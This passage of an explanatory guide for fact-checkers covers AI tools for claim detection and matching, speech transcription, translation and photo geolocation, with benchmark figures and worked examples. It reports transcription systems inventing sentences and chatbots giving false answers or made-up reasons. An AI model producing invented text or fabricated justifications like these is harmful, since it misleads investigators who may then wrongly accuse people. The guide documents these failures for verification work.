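At ten seconds each, the 900 sentences that the system flagged by mistake waste two and a half hours. The 100 that it missed go unchecked because they are spread among 98,200 sentences that nobody will read. An auditor who read a random 1,000 of the unflagged sentences would find about one that deserved checking, and more than a third of the time would find none. If recall fell to 80%, the number of missed claims would double, but the sample would still turn up only about two, so the audit could hardly detect the drop.

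A team can learn more about what the system misses by comparing its output with an independently compiled list, such as the claims that other fact-checkers covered that week. If 50 of those claims appeared in the monitored sources and the system flagged 40, its recall was 80%. Other fact-checkers tend to notice prominent claims, so recall on obscure ones is probably lower.

Full Fact's senior data scientist, David Corney, told German media executives in June 2025, "We also don't miss things which are important", according to the newsletter News Machines. That may be true, but the newsletter gives no recall figure to support it. Full Fact's slide deck *Bad information ruins lives* (2021) says that claim detection had increased the number of claims found a thousandfold. This shows that the tool finds far more claims than people did before, but not how many it misses.

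The missed claims are also unlikely to be a random selection. A keyword list drawn up before a crisis won't contain the name of the town where it happens. Splitting text into sentences loses other claims, because "That's twice as many as last year" is meaningless without the sentence before it. Discarding predictions can also exclude claims that need checking. Full Fact's *Culture & Society* page lists a check of a viral video that used AI to claim falsely that Bill Gates had said a billion people would die by 2027 because of water shortages. A transcript of such a video might contain only the prediction. Fact-checkers need to establish whether Gates said it, and the classifier can't tell that from the sentence.

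Even so, reading by hand would miss more. One person reading a sentence every five seconds gets through about 5,000 in a seven-hour day. Picking those at random from the 100,000 would turn up about 50 of the 1,000 worth checking. An experienced journalist who knows which sources to watch would find many more, but still far fewer than 900. By the cost test, an organisation can therefore fully delegate discarding sentences, as long as people review the flagged ones and someone still reads the most important sources directly. For an investigator of attacks, those would include the channels where footage from the area usually appears first.

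Ranking may lose more claims than detection does. An editor who reads only the top 50 entries never sees the other 1,750, however high the system's recall is. Missing a trivial claim matters little, since the team would never have checked it, but the most harmful claims need to reach the top of the list. A team could test whether they do by asking people to rate a mix of high-ranked and low-ranked claims without showing them the scores.

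### How claim matching works

Claim matching can start with new material, as when an investigator with a new video looks for an earlier fact-check that covers it. Full Fact more often starts with a finished fact-check and looks for people repeating the claim, so that it can ask them for a correction. For example, its tool found that several MPs had repeated the same misleading claim about migrant numbers, and staff contacted the MPs.

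Full Fact's *Towards a common definition of claim matching* (2021) says that two claims match if they have the same truth conditions, meaning that no possible state of the world makes one true and the other false. Sometimes a match in one direction is enough. A fact-check that establishes that inflation is exactly 2.9% also answers the claim that it is "about 3%", but one that establishes only that inflation is about 3% doesn't settle whether it is exactly 2.9%.

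A typical matching system has four steps:

1. **Embed.** A model turns each claim into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that claims with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system does this for the whole archive of old fact-checks in advance.
2. **Retrieve.** The system picks the old claims whose vectors are closest to the new one, perhaps 50 of them.
3. **Rerank.** A language model reads the new claim alongside these candidates and puts the most relevant first. Doing this for hundreds of thousands of old claims would take too long, but 50 are manageable.
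4. **Decide.** A person or a model determines whether the best candidate really answers the new claim.

The fourth step is necessary because similar claims can be true under quite different conditions. Full Fact gives the example of "Boris Johnson stated that inflation fell to 2%" and the same sentence about Emmanuel Macron. The sentences are nearly identical, but evidence that one man said this doesn't show that the other did. When Full Fact first compared vectors, the method "often confused different people or places", so its engineers added a component that recognises names. By 2022, the system also used BM25, a standard formula that scores texts by the words they share, and a small neural network that turned all these signals into the probability of a match (Corney, 2022, *Searching News Media for Repeated Claims*). Full Fact has since added a generative model, which needs far fewer training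 examples and so is easier to adapt to new languages.

Finding repeats of claims that have already been fact-checked is difficult because real matches are rare. News Machines reports that Full Fact's system makes 10 million comparisons a day and finds dozens of genuine matches. If it wrongly accepted one pair in 100,000, it would produce about 100 false alerts a day, probably more than the real ones.

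### How often systems find the right fact-check

Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025) organised the largest recent comparison, a competition called *SemEval-2025 Task 7*. Teams had to match social media posts to claims in an archive of more than 250,000 that professionals had already checked. The measure was success@10, the share of posts for which at least one relevant fact-check appeared among the system's ten suggestions. One test paired each post with fact-checks in the same language, while the other allowed the languages to differ.

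| | Posts | BM25 | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 4,276 | 81.2% | 96.0% |
| Languages may differ | 4,000 | 60.3% | 85.9% |

The winning team didn't submit a description of its system, but two other teams with similar scores used different methods. TIFIN India translated everything into English, retrieved 50 candidates for each post and had a language model rerank them. RACAI fine-tuned a multilingual embedding model and did no reranking. Both scored 93.8% in the same-language test, while in the cross-language test RACAI scored 82.5% and TIFIN India 81.0%. Reranking is common, but these results suggest it isn't clearly necessary for getting a relevant fact-check into the top ten. Newer language models would probably rerank better than the ones these teams used, but they still couldn't recover a fact-check that the retrieval step missed.

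The 85.9% figure makes matching across languages look easier than it is. Peng and colleagues report that 36% of the pairs in that test were in the same language. If the winning system did as well on those pairs as it had in the same-language test, it succeeded on only about 80% of the rest. More than two-thirds of the remaining pairs linked a Hindi post to an English fact-check, so the result is also weak evidence of how well the system would match a Polish post to a Turkish fact-check. The size of the archive matters too. The winner scored 100% on Malay posts, for which it had only 686 claims to search, and 91.6% on English posts, for which it had 145,287.

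Other errors in the data can make a system's score too low. When researchers inspected the results for 87 posts, they found many valid matches that the dataset didn't record, especially across languages, and a system would get no credit for finding them. Matching by text also has limits. In a sample of 100 links between posts and fact-checks, about 15 depended on something visible in a picture or video. If the caption on the forty-second video said only "Look what they did", a reverse image search would be more useful than any of these systems.

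When a system fails to find an existing fact-check, the investigator sees ten irrelevant suggestions and may conclude that nobody has checked the claim. This is usually a fairly minor error, since the investigator repeats the work and probably reaches the same verdict. It is more serious when speed matters or when the old fact-check contains evidence that has since disappeared from the web. Missing a repeat of a false claim can also do harm, because the repeat goes uncorrected. Full Fact's investigation of a claim that the UK had the world's 12th-largest "female health gap" led to corrections from the *Lancet*, the *BMJ*, the Scottish government and the libraries of both Houses of Parliament. Full Fact credits its tools with helping to show how widely people had repeated the claim.

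Later competitions have tested a similar search for scientific sources. A post says something like "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work", without a link, and the system has to find the study. For each post, the system gets 1 point if it ranks the right paper first, 1/2 if second, and so on down to 1/5 for fifth, and 0 otherwise. The average over all posts is called MRR@5. Hafid and colleagues report that in 2025 the best system scored 0.68 on English posts, while BM25 scored 0.43. In 2026, the winner averaged 0.76 across English, French and German, but the test posts were different, so the two years' scores aren't directly comparable. A score of 0.76 means that the right paper came first for at most 76% of posts. That is good enough for suggesting papers to a fact-checker, but a person still needs to check a paper before it is cited.

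### When the old verdict no longer fits

Full Fact checked an old video of Dubai airport that people had shared as footage of recent attacks on the airport in Riyadh. The archive might contain that fact-check, rated "false", when someone later posts the same video with an accurate caption that names Dubai and gives the original date.

The two captions may differ only in the place and date, so their vectors are close together, the system retrieves the old fact-check, and the reranker puts it first. That article is the most useful one in the archive because it identifies the video's source, and the result would count as a success under success@10. But if software then copies the old rating onto the new post, it labels a true caption false.

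Other small changes have different effects:

| New post | Is the caption true? | Effect of copying the old "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Same video, "Riyadh airport under attack" | No | Correct |
| Same video, "Dubai airport", with the original date | Yes | Labels a true caption false |
| Same video, "Dubai airport this morning" | No | Correct label, and the article shows that the footage is old |
| New, genuine video, "Riyadh airport under attack" | Yes | Labels real footage of an attack false |

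The last case is the most dangerous, and a system that compares only text would rate it the strongest match because the captions are identical. Even a claim with no video can become true or false over time while its wording stays the same. Full Fact pointed out in 2021 that "inflation is 2.5%" had been true in the UK for five months of the previous ten years.

A wrong match can still produce the right label, which makes wrong matches harder to measure. Full Fact also checked a video in which AI made it look as if Elon Musk had said that over a billion people could die by 2030 because of water shortages. If a system confused this with the Bill Gates video, it would still label the claim false, and a test that compared only ratings would count the result as correct.

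It helps to separate findings about a video from findings about its caption. Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) covers a clip that had circulated since 2025 and resurfaced in October 2026 with claims about Ukrainian military losses. The finding that the clip is AI-generated holds whatever the caption, so software could safely attach it to every exact copy. The finding that it doesn't show Ukraine is only relevant to captions about Ukraine. If an archive stored the two findings separately, software could apply the first automatically and leave the second for a person to review.

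### Suggesting a match and sending one

When software only suggests a match, a person reads the old article and compares it with the new claim. This is reviewed delegation, and it suits the technology well. An irrelevant suggestion takes seconds to dismiss, so the system should offer several candidates, preferably too many rather than too few. Success@10 is a reasonable measure here. The reviewer needs to see the old claim, its date, the place and the speaker next to the new one, since these details are the most likely to differ. An empty list doesn't prove that no fact-check exists.

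Investigators can search for earlier fact-checks without a specialised system. Many fact-checkers tag their articles with ClaimReview, a standard machine-readable format for recording the claim, who made it and how the fact-checker rated it. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Mastering automated fact-checking* explains how to search these tags through Google at the start of an investigation. It advises journalists to open the article every time, because AI can invent ratings, and never to rely on a single automated debunk. If a result says that a video dates from 2018, they should also look for the original 2018 upload.

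The WhatsApp chatbots of AFP and Maldita.es send answers automatically, which is much closer to full delegation. They are tiplines, numbers to which people can forward suspicious messages, including claims from private chats that no monitoring system can access. Full Fact describes a project in which Meedan, a non-profit that builds tools for fact-checkers, matched WhatsApp messages with Indian fact-checks in five languages. If a message matches, the user gets the article at once, while the subject is still on their mind, and the organisation doesn't need staff on duty all night.

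High scores on tests such as SemEval's don't show that this is safe, because every post in that competition had a matching fact-check, while many tipline messages have none. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive in a day and 300 of them have a matching fact-check in the archive. The software sends the right article to 270 of those 300 users and nothing to the other 30. It also finds a false match for 5% of the remaining 700 messages, so 35 users get an irrelevant article. Those 35 errors make up more than one in nine of the 305 replies, and a test containing only messages with matches would miss all of them.

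An organisation that wants to send matches automatically therefore has to test the system on messages that no existing fact-check answers, and set the threshold high enough that it usually sends nothing when a match is uncertain. Unanswered messages can go to a person. The software should compare names, places, dates and numbers separately instead of relying on overall similarity, and it has to convert phrases like "last night" into actual dates first. Verdicts on claims that change over time, such as inflation figures, need an expiry date. Sending the whole article, with the claim it checked at the top, is also safer than sending only the word "false". A user who asked about Dubai and receives an article about Riyadh can see that something is wrong, although some users won't read far enough to notice.

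General-purpose chatbots already reuse fact-checks with no fact-checker involved. In August 2026, Full Fact published an analysis of chatbots' answers about false claims and found that some improved once its articles were online. For example, all the models that had been wrong about a fake Ryanair picture then gave correct answers. But a chatbot that writes its own answer can find the right fact-check and still get something wrong. Answers from Grok, the chatbot on X, had falsely stated that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused the UK of having "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its check, Grok's answer corrected that error but introduced another by stating that Mamdani wasn't the mayor of New York.

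## Transcribing and translating

Claim matching works on text, so when footage is in a language the team doesn't speak, someone first has to transcribe the speech and translate it. Fact-checkers routinely give both jobs to AI.

Few teams have much choice about using AI to transcribe and translate. A small organisation can't employ a speaker of every language it comes across, and a person needs several hours to type out an hour of speech that software can transcribe in a few minutes. Keeping the original recording is little help to a team that can't understand it, even though it makes delegating feel safe.

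### Error rates in transcripts

Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate (WER). They compare it with a careful human transcript and count the words that the software replaced, left out or added:

> WER = (replaced + omitted + added words) ÷ words in the human transcript

A transcript's word error rate (WER) can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words. WER counts every word equally. If a witness says "The soldiers did not fire on the crowd" and the software drops "not", the WER is one word in eight, or 12.5%. Dropping either "the" would give the same score.

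AI transcribes clear speech in widely spoken languages very well. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking of 86 systems. As of March 2026, the lowest average word error rate was 5.4% on short English recordings and 7.3% on long ones. But many such tests use recordings of people reading aloud, which is rare in footage of an attack. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses recent YouTube videos, mostly of spontaneous conversation. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) tests five systems on videos and podcasts in which people mix English with other languages spoken in Africa.

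| Speech | Source of figure | Lowest WER of any system |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, read aloud | Srivastav and colleagues | 2.3% |
| English, short recordings of several kinds | Srivastav and colleagues | 5.4% |
| Indian English, YouTube | Tu and colleagues | 7.0% |
| Scottish English, YouTube | Tu and colleagues | 23.7% |
| Syrian Arabic, YouTube | Tu and colleagues | 13.8% |
| Iraqi Arabic, YouTube | Tu and colleagues | 28.5% |
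| Egyptian Arabic, YouTube | Tu and colleagues | 37.1% |
| Moroccan Arabic, YouTube | Tu and colleagues | 51.3% |
| Speech mixed with English, average of 12 languages | Ashungafac and colleagues | 35.9% |

Different systems came first in different rows, so no single product achieves all of these figures. The type of recording matters as much as the language. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash had a WER of 13% for Egyptian Arabic on sentences read aloud and 41% on the YouTube videos. Conflict footage is probably harder still, because Tu and colleagues excluded recordings in which noise, music or overlapping voices made most of the speech unintelligible.

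Newer transcription systems haven't reliably closed the gap between accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of English recordings, and compared a standard accent in each set with the accent the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. For some accents, a newer system was as much as 65 points worse than an older one. Developers can easily overlook this, since only 12 of the 61 tests in their technical reports considered accent diversity. A team should therefore test a new version on its own recordings before upgrading.

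For many African languages, a typical system is close to useless. *PazaBench* (2026) groups 39 of them by language family, and the median word error rate (WER) is above 96% in every family. WER can overstate how bad a transcript is, because it counts a word with one wrong sound as completely wrong. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (Chen, Adeleke and Downey, 2026) describes a test on Yoruba in which a system got 79% of words wrong but only 31% of characters. A Yoruba speaker could probably work out much of such a transcript, but a keyword search would miss most of the words.

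Many teams want transcripts so they can search them, but a search will miss any word the system got wrong. If a system gets half the words wrong, a search for a town's name will miss roughly half of its mentions. The problem is worse when speakers switch languages. Ashungafac and colleagues found that systems sometimes delete the English words in a sentence.

### Words nobody said

Most speech recognition errors sound like the words they replace, but Whisper, a free speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, became notorious for inventing text. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from a research collection on aphasia (a language disorder) through the system. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they introduced violence. They were more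 common when speakers paused for a long time.

Whisper is still the most widely used open transcription system, though no longer the most accurate, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026). Its large-v3 version produced text for 62% of clips containing only room noise, 90% of clips of other sounds without speech, and 97% of clips of music. Zolkepli attributes this to a part of Whisper that works like a language model and continues with plausible text when the audio provides little information.

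Other systems also invent text, though perhaps less often. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three newer recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR, produced text for 25% to 29% of clips that contained only noise. For *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), annotators listened to real business calls and marked all the text invented by seven systems, four of them versions of Whisper and three from Nvidia. Each system invented text in at least 21% of the clips, but the researchers had picked clips on which the systems disagreed, so the normal rate is much lower.

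Whisper-type systems sometimes repeat themselves endlessly or write words where there was no speech, and the rate depends heavily on the recording. Zolkepli searched several collections for these errors and found them in 55% of clips from a collection of noisy YouTube audio and 0.05% of clips from parliamentary debates. Standard tests miss the problem because their makers cut recordings down to the parts where someone is talking. A video with explosions, running feet and a few shouted words is close to the worst case.

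Training a system to write nothing when no one is speaking can make it omit real speech. One Malaysian version of Whisper wrote words for only 9% of the clips of non-speech sounds, but it also recovered just 41% of phrases that people had spoken, compared with 70% for the original. Zolkepli reduced both errors by also training Whisper on computer-generated speech containing the phrases it tends to invent. For an investigator, the best system is one that marks the words it cannot make out. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) found that, in heavy noise, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes marked words as unintelligible and sometimes made them up.

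### Translation in large and small languages

In languages with plenty of text online, older translation tests are now too easy to distinguish between good systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers of a major annual competition chose harder texts. On the hard items of another test, *M-GATE* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5, set to reason at length, scored between 0.75 and 0.92 out of 1 depending on the language. The older GPT-5 scored between 0.71 and 0.89.

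Translation quality falls steeply as languages get smaller. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built a system for 1,600 languages and scored it out of 100 by how much its wording overlapped with a human translation. Translating into English, one version scored 65 for languages with the most training data, 39 for those with little and 28 for those with very little. But size isn't a reliable guide. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), people rated the best translations at 4.46 out of 5 for Hausa and only 2.20 for Fongbe, another West African language. The choice of model also matters. When *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) sent texts through African and South American languages and back, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75 out of 100 and the next-best model scored 44.

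Transcription errors carry over into translation. Tu and colleagues tested speech translation into Chinese from 11 languages and regional varieties. Moroccan Arabic had the highest transcription error rate, and three of the four translation systems also got their lowest scores for it on COMET, a standard measure of translation quality.

Slang and codes have had less testing than dialects. Russian and Ukrainian soldiers call the dead "200s" and the wounded "300s". A good model will probably recognise these terms because they are well known, but it can't be expected to recognise a code that one unit made up recently.

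Fact-checkers in small languages noticed the unevenness early. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI is already helping fact-checkers*, a journalist interviewed three organisations in 2024. The Norwegian one called ChatGPT "a terrific translator for us", though it occasionally answered in Danish. In Georgia, MythDetector used a tool for finding similar posts that had not been trained on Georgian. It could match posts that named the same politician or media outlet, but not posts on the same subject. GhanaFact, in a country with over 100 local languages, refused to use AI for fact-checks at all. Models have improved a lot since then, so a Georgian or Ghanaian team should test current ones before ruling them out. But the figures for Fongbe suggest that GhanaFact's caution is still reasonable for some languages.

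### One word, two accusations

A bad translation is usually harder to spot than a bad transcript. Wrong words in a transcript often break up the sentence, but language models write fluent English even when they mistranslate the original. Alastruey and colleagues give a Swedish example in which "one of the cucumbers grew bigger" became "one of the tomatoes grew bigger". Automatic quality measures barely penalised the error because almost everything else in the sentence was right. A reader who doesn't know Swedish would have no reason to doubt the translation.

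Yoruba uses accents and dots to mark tones and vowels, but many transcripts leave them out. Ashungafac and colleagues point out that "oko" without its marks can mean farm, husband, vehicle or spear. Suppose a video from Nigeria shows a woman's body beside a road, and the software transcribes a man's off-camera shout in Yoruba as "oko lo pa a". He could be saying that her husband killed her ("ọkọ") or that a vehicle did ("ọkọ̀", with a lower tone on the second vowel).

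The translation system has to output one reading, and "Her husband killed her" is a natural English sentence even if it is the wrong translation. If it is wrong, a team that publishes it accuses a man of murder based on a witness's description of a road accident. A Yoruba speaker would have to listen to the recording to settle the matter, because the typed transcript fits both readings.

### Whether back-translation or a second model would catch it

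Back-translation means translating a translation back into the original language to check whether the meaning has survived. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested it on 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. The participants saw English health guidance with Spanish translations, half of which were unsafe to share, and decided whether to share each one. They made the right decision 72% of the time when shown a back-translation, 77% when shown a table of questions with answers drawn from the original and from the back-translation, 69% when shown an AI's written assessment, and 65% when suspected errors were highlighted. They were generally better at recognising good translations than bad ones.

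These results are probably too favourable for an investigator. The participants could read the original and compare it with the back-translation. An investigator who can't read Yoruba has only the English, and Ki and colleagues say that back-translation wouldn't suit such a reader. Software could compare the original Yoruba with the back-translation instead. But the researchers had also planted the errors in the translations, so the system that translated them back hadn't made those errors.

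Back-translation can catch some real errors but miss others. If a model translates the Swedish word for cucumbers as "tomatoes", translating that back gives the Swedish word for tomatoes, which doesn't match the original. If it translates the unmarked Yoruba word "oko" as "husband", translating that back gives "ọkọ", which matches the original once its marks are removed, even though the translation may be wrong. Back-translation can also raise false alarms, because models translate out of small languages better than into them. When Alastruey and colleagues had models translate Bible passages from English into about 1,560 languages, many models that could interpret a language failed to write it.

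A second model does better at some of this. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), which compared models as judges of translations, GPT-5.4 was the best at detecting major errors. Other models flagged too many errors, and DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged more than twice as many as human annotators did. But a second model that reads the same transcript without tone marks has no more information than the first, and may well choose the same meaning of "oko". A model that works from the audio has a better chance of choosing the right one, although Chen and colleagues found that tones were the hardest feature of Yoruba for the systems they tested.

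Disagreement between two speech recognisers is a useful warning that a passage is difficult, but agreement is weaker evidence that the transcript is right, because different systems can invent the same text. Barański and colleagues found 13 words and phrases, including "okay" and "thank you", that all seven systems in their study invented. Some newer recognisers were also trained on transcripts that Whisper produced, so they may make the same errors as Whisper.

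The table gives the likely result of each check, judging by how it works. Nobody has measured all of these combinations.

| Error | Back-translation | Second model, same transcript | Second model, original audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator picks a plainly wrong word | Usually catches it | Usually catches it | Usually catches it |
| Transcript leaves a word ambiguous | Misses it | Often misses it | May catch it |
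| Recogniser mishears a word | Misses it | Catches it only if the sentence sounds odd | Often catches it |
| Recogniser invents a sentence | Misses it | Usually misses it | Often catches it, except for stock phrases |

### A procedure

The checks above can tell a team where to look first, but none of them can replace a speaker for the words that matter. A team can keep the speaker's share of the work small:

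1. Save the original file, and have the software put a timestamp on every line of the transcript so that anyone can find the words again.
2. Establish the language and dialect before choosing the software. Ashungafac and colleagues told each system the main language in advance and still got high error rates.
3. Use the machine transcript and translation to sort and search the footage. Search in the original language as well as in translation, and try several spellings of each name.
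4. Mark every passage that the team wants to quote or that could decide the case. Names, places, numbers, dates and the word "not" deserve particular attention, as does anything about who did what to whom.
5. Have a speaker listen to those passages and write down what they hear before they see the machine's version, which might influence them. Someone from the area is best, because they are more likely to know the dialect and local slang.
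6. Keep the original words, the translation, the timestamps and any doubts the speaker had in one record.

Investigators can fully delegate sorting and searching this way, provided that a speaker of the language also listens to a random sample of the clips the search did not return. For quotations and decisive words, the machine's version is only a draft that a speaker needs to check. Checking the forty-second video might take ten minutes, which is worth it to avoid accusing the wrong person.

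A team that can't find someone who speaks the language can still use the translation as a lead, and it can check some leads without a speaker. If the translation says the man shouted the name of a street, the team can compare that street with the buildings in the video. It can't check in the same way whether he blamed a husband or a vehicle, so it should leave the accusation out until a Yoruba speaker has listened to the recording.

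## Finding where and when a picture was taken

If someone in a video shouts a street name, investigators know where to start looking. More often they have only rooftops, a road and a caption that may be false, and have to work out the location from the picture itself.

People worked out where photographs were taken long before the internet. The explorer Frederick Cook claimed to have made the first ascent of Denali, in Alaska, in 1906, and offered as proof a photograph he said showed the summit. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that his claim was discredited partly because others traced the photograph to a different mountain.

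### Proposing a place and confirming it

An investigator starts with clues that rule out most of the world, such as the script on a sign, the shape of the roofs, the vegetation or the design of the roadside posts. In the online game GeoGuessr, players use such clues to guess the location of a Google Street View scene. Talreja and colleagues had three of the best players, including the 2025 world champion, write down how they combine the clues. One player decided that a mountain road was in Argentina, probably in the Córdoba mountains, and then used the angles of the ridge and the road to find a provincial road that matched.

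This produces only a candidate location. To confirm it, the investigator matches fixed features, such as building corners and ridgelines, against satellite or street-level images. Fact-checkers at the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), in *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), describe doing this by eye as slow and laborious. AI is attractive mainly because it can reduce the number of places they have to check.

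It doesn't matter whether a candidate location came from a tip, a hunch or a chatbot, as long as somebody confirms it. If the chatbot fails to suggest the right place, the investigator is no worse off, provided they keep looking.

Even a fairly unreliable tool can save time. Suppose finding a street by hand takes three hours, and comparing a spot the tool proposes with the picture takes five minutes. The proposal is worth checking if it has more than a 5 in 180 chance of being right, or about 3%. If it is right 19% of the time, checking it first saves 29 minutes on average.

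### How close the proposals come

Bellingcat has tested for several years whether chatbots can work out where a photo was taken. They struggled in 2023, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a post on a map blog. In June 2025, Bellingcat gave 25 travel photos to each of 20 models. A few of OpenAI's models slightly outperformed Google Lens, a reverse image search tool, and the other models did worse than Lens. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* names OpenAI's o4-mini-high as the clear winner of that round. By August, Google's AI Mode had overtaken it.

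The largest recent test is in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026), by the AI company Anthropic. It used 6,000 photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr, spread across the continents, and excluded those that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups. The models had no search engine, map or metadata. For comparison, Anthropic cited a 2024 study of 458 GeoGuessr duels.

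| | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr players, Champion Division | 151 km | – |
| GeoGuessr players, Master Division | 174 km | – |
| GeoGuessr players, Gold Division | 1,714 km | – |

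Champion Division players are the top 0.01%, and Anthropic concluded that the best models were "approaching superhuman capabilities" with outdoor photos. The comparison is indirect because the players and the models saw different pictures, and nobody knows how well the champions would have done on the 6,000 photos. The models were at a disadvantage because they got a single frame, while the players could turn and move around the scene. But players also use clues that Flickr photos don't contain. The experts in Talreja and colleagues' study cited the Street View car, the quality of its camera and the countries Google has covered.

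The models might also have seen some of the Flickr photos in training. Anthropic addressed this by testing photos from after the models' training data ended, and got similar results.

*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison between models and people, because it tested 23 models on the locations from 42 rounds of GeoGuessr world finals. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, while the better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770. The model's average rose to 4,646 when the researchers stopped it from moving around the scene. Conditions still differed, since the finalists had one minute and a map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map. Taking the better of two guesses also raises the human score, and the test didn't include the Mythos models.

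It is still unclear whether the best models would beat the champions, but an investigator needs to know how often a suggestion leads to the right street. A median error of 37 km isn't much help with that. A circle of that radius covers about 4,300 square kilometres, almost three times the area of Greater London, and half the time the true location lies outside it. The share of suggestions within 1 km is more informative, since a circle of that radius covers about three square kilometres, which a person can search on a satellite image fairly quickly.

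Bellingcat's latest test, in October 2026, is closer to an investigator's problem. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) used 52 photos that had never appeared online, so no model could have memorised them or found a copy. They chose photos that were harder to locate than those in earlier rounds and asked for a single set of coordinates for each. Several models placed at least 10 of the photos within 1 km, and the best placed more than half within 25 km. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, but none came close to finding the exact spot every time.

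Ten out of 52 is 19%, and with so few photos the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 11% to 32%. The interval is too wide to rank models that differ by two or three photos. It includes Anthropic's 23.7%, so the two tests are compatible even though they used different photos and mostly different models. For now, it is reasonable to expect a good chatbot to place about one in five outdoor photos within walking distance of the right spot, and more if they contain a readable sign or a landmark.

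The Paper had better results in November 2026, when it tested six tools on ten photos that its staff had taken in ten countries. The free version of ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km and placed six of the ten photos within 1 km of the correct location. However, The Paper ran the test only once, and with so few photos, the 95% confidence interval for that success rate is about 31% to 83%.

Before the test, The Paper's fact-checkers ranked the ten photos by how hard they looked. The one they thought easiest, a Los Angeles street with a clear bus stop sign and a landmark building, came seventh in the tools' combined score, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. The tools did best on a photo from Spain that the fact-checkers had ranked in the middle, which all six placed within 1 km of the correct location. Ten photos are too few to establish a pattern, especially when one error explains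 much of the Los Angeles result. Still, trying AI on a hard photo takes so little effort that a team has little reason to use it only on photos that look easy. Nor does a team have much reason to skip checking the AI's answer because a photo looks easy.

### What the score rewards

Many of these tests use GeoGuessr's scoring system, which researchers have worked out from the game:

> score = 5,000 × e^(−d ÷ 1,492.7)

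Here d is the distance in kilometres between the guess and the true location. The formula suits a game about recognising countries, but it gives nearly the same score to errors that mean very different amounts of work for an investigator.

| Error | Score | Area within that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 4,998 | 0.8 km² |
| 5 km | 4,983 | 79 km² |
| 50 km | 4,835 | 7,900 km² |
| 500 km | 3,577 | 785,000 km² |

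Reducing the error from 5 km to 500 m makes the search area 100 times smaller but earns only 15 points. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a Mean Log Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts every tenfold improvement equally, whether from 500 km to 50 km or from 5 km to 500 m.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In The Paper's test, ChatGPT had a far better median than the commercial service GeoSeer or the Chinese chatbot Doubao, but those two had the highest total scores because they made fewer huge errors. Similarly, in Anthropic's table, Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 is 1.7 times as likely to get within 1 km.

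An investigator who checks every proposed location should want a tool that is often very close, even if it is sometimes far off. Suppose Tool A places seven photos out of ten within 500 m and the other three on the wrong side of the world, while Tool B is 100 km off every time. Tool A scores about 35,000 points and Tool B almost 46,800. But with Tool A, the investigator finds the right street for seven photos and wastes a few minutes on the other three. With Tool B, the investigator never gets close enough to find a street. Tool B would be better only for a job such as sorting photos by country with nobody checking.

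GeoGuessr's formula also penalizes declining to answer, because any guess earns more than zero and "I don't know" earns nothing. Grok 4.3, from xAI, averaged only 1,547 points on 80 locations that Mao and colleagues picked themselves. On the locations where it gave an answer, it averaged 4,419, more than GPT-5.4 averaged over all 80. Grok may have answered only the easier ones, but an investigator might well prefer a tool that does that.

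Naming the street is also much harder than naming the country. In another part of Mao and colleagues' benchmark, the five strongest models named the right country 81.5% to 88.9% of the time, but the right street only 27.3% to 45.5%. There were just 11 street questions, so the street scores represent three to five correct answers.

### Right country, unreliable reasons

A chatbot usually explains its guess, and the explanation can look like confirmation, but a person still has to confirm the location. Talreja and colleagues tested how far to trust these explanations, using 500 Street View scenes and 800 explanations written by three experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at naming the country, with 91.2% accuracy. The experts' accuracy ranged from 90.0% to 97.3% on the scenes they judged.

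To score the explanations, the researchers had another model compare each one with an expert's. Precision measured how well the model's points matched the expert's, and recall measured how well they covered the expert's. The experts averaged an F1 of only 56.7 out of 100 against one another, because two experts often rely on different clues. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 43.7. A text-only model given the location but not the picture scored 18.1 by making up plausible clues, and some small open models scored barely higher.

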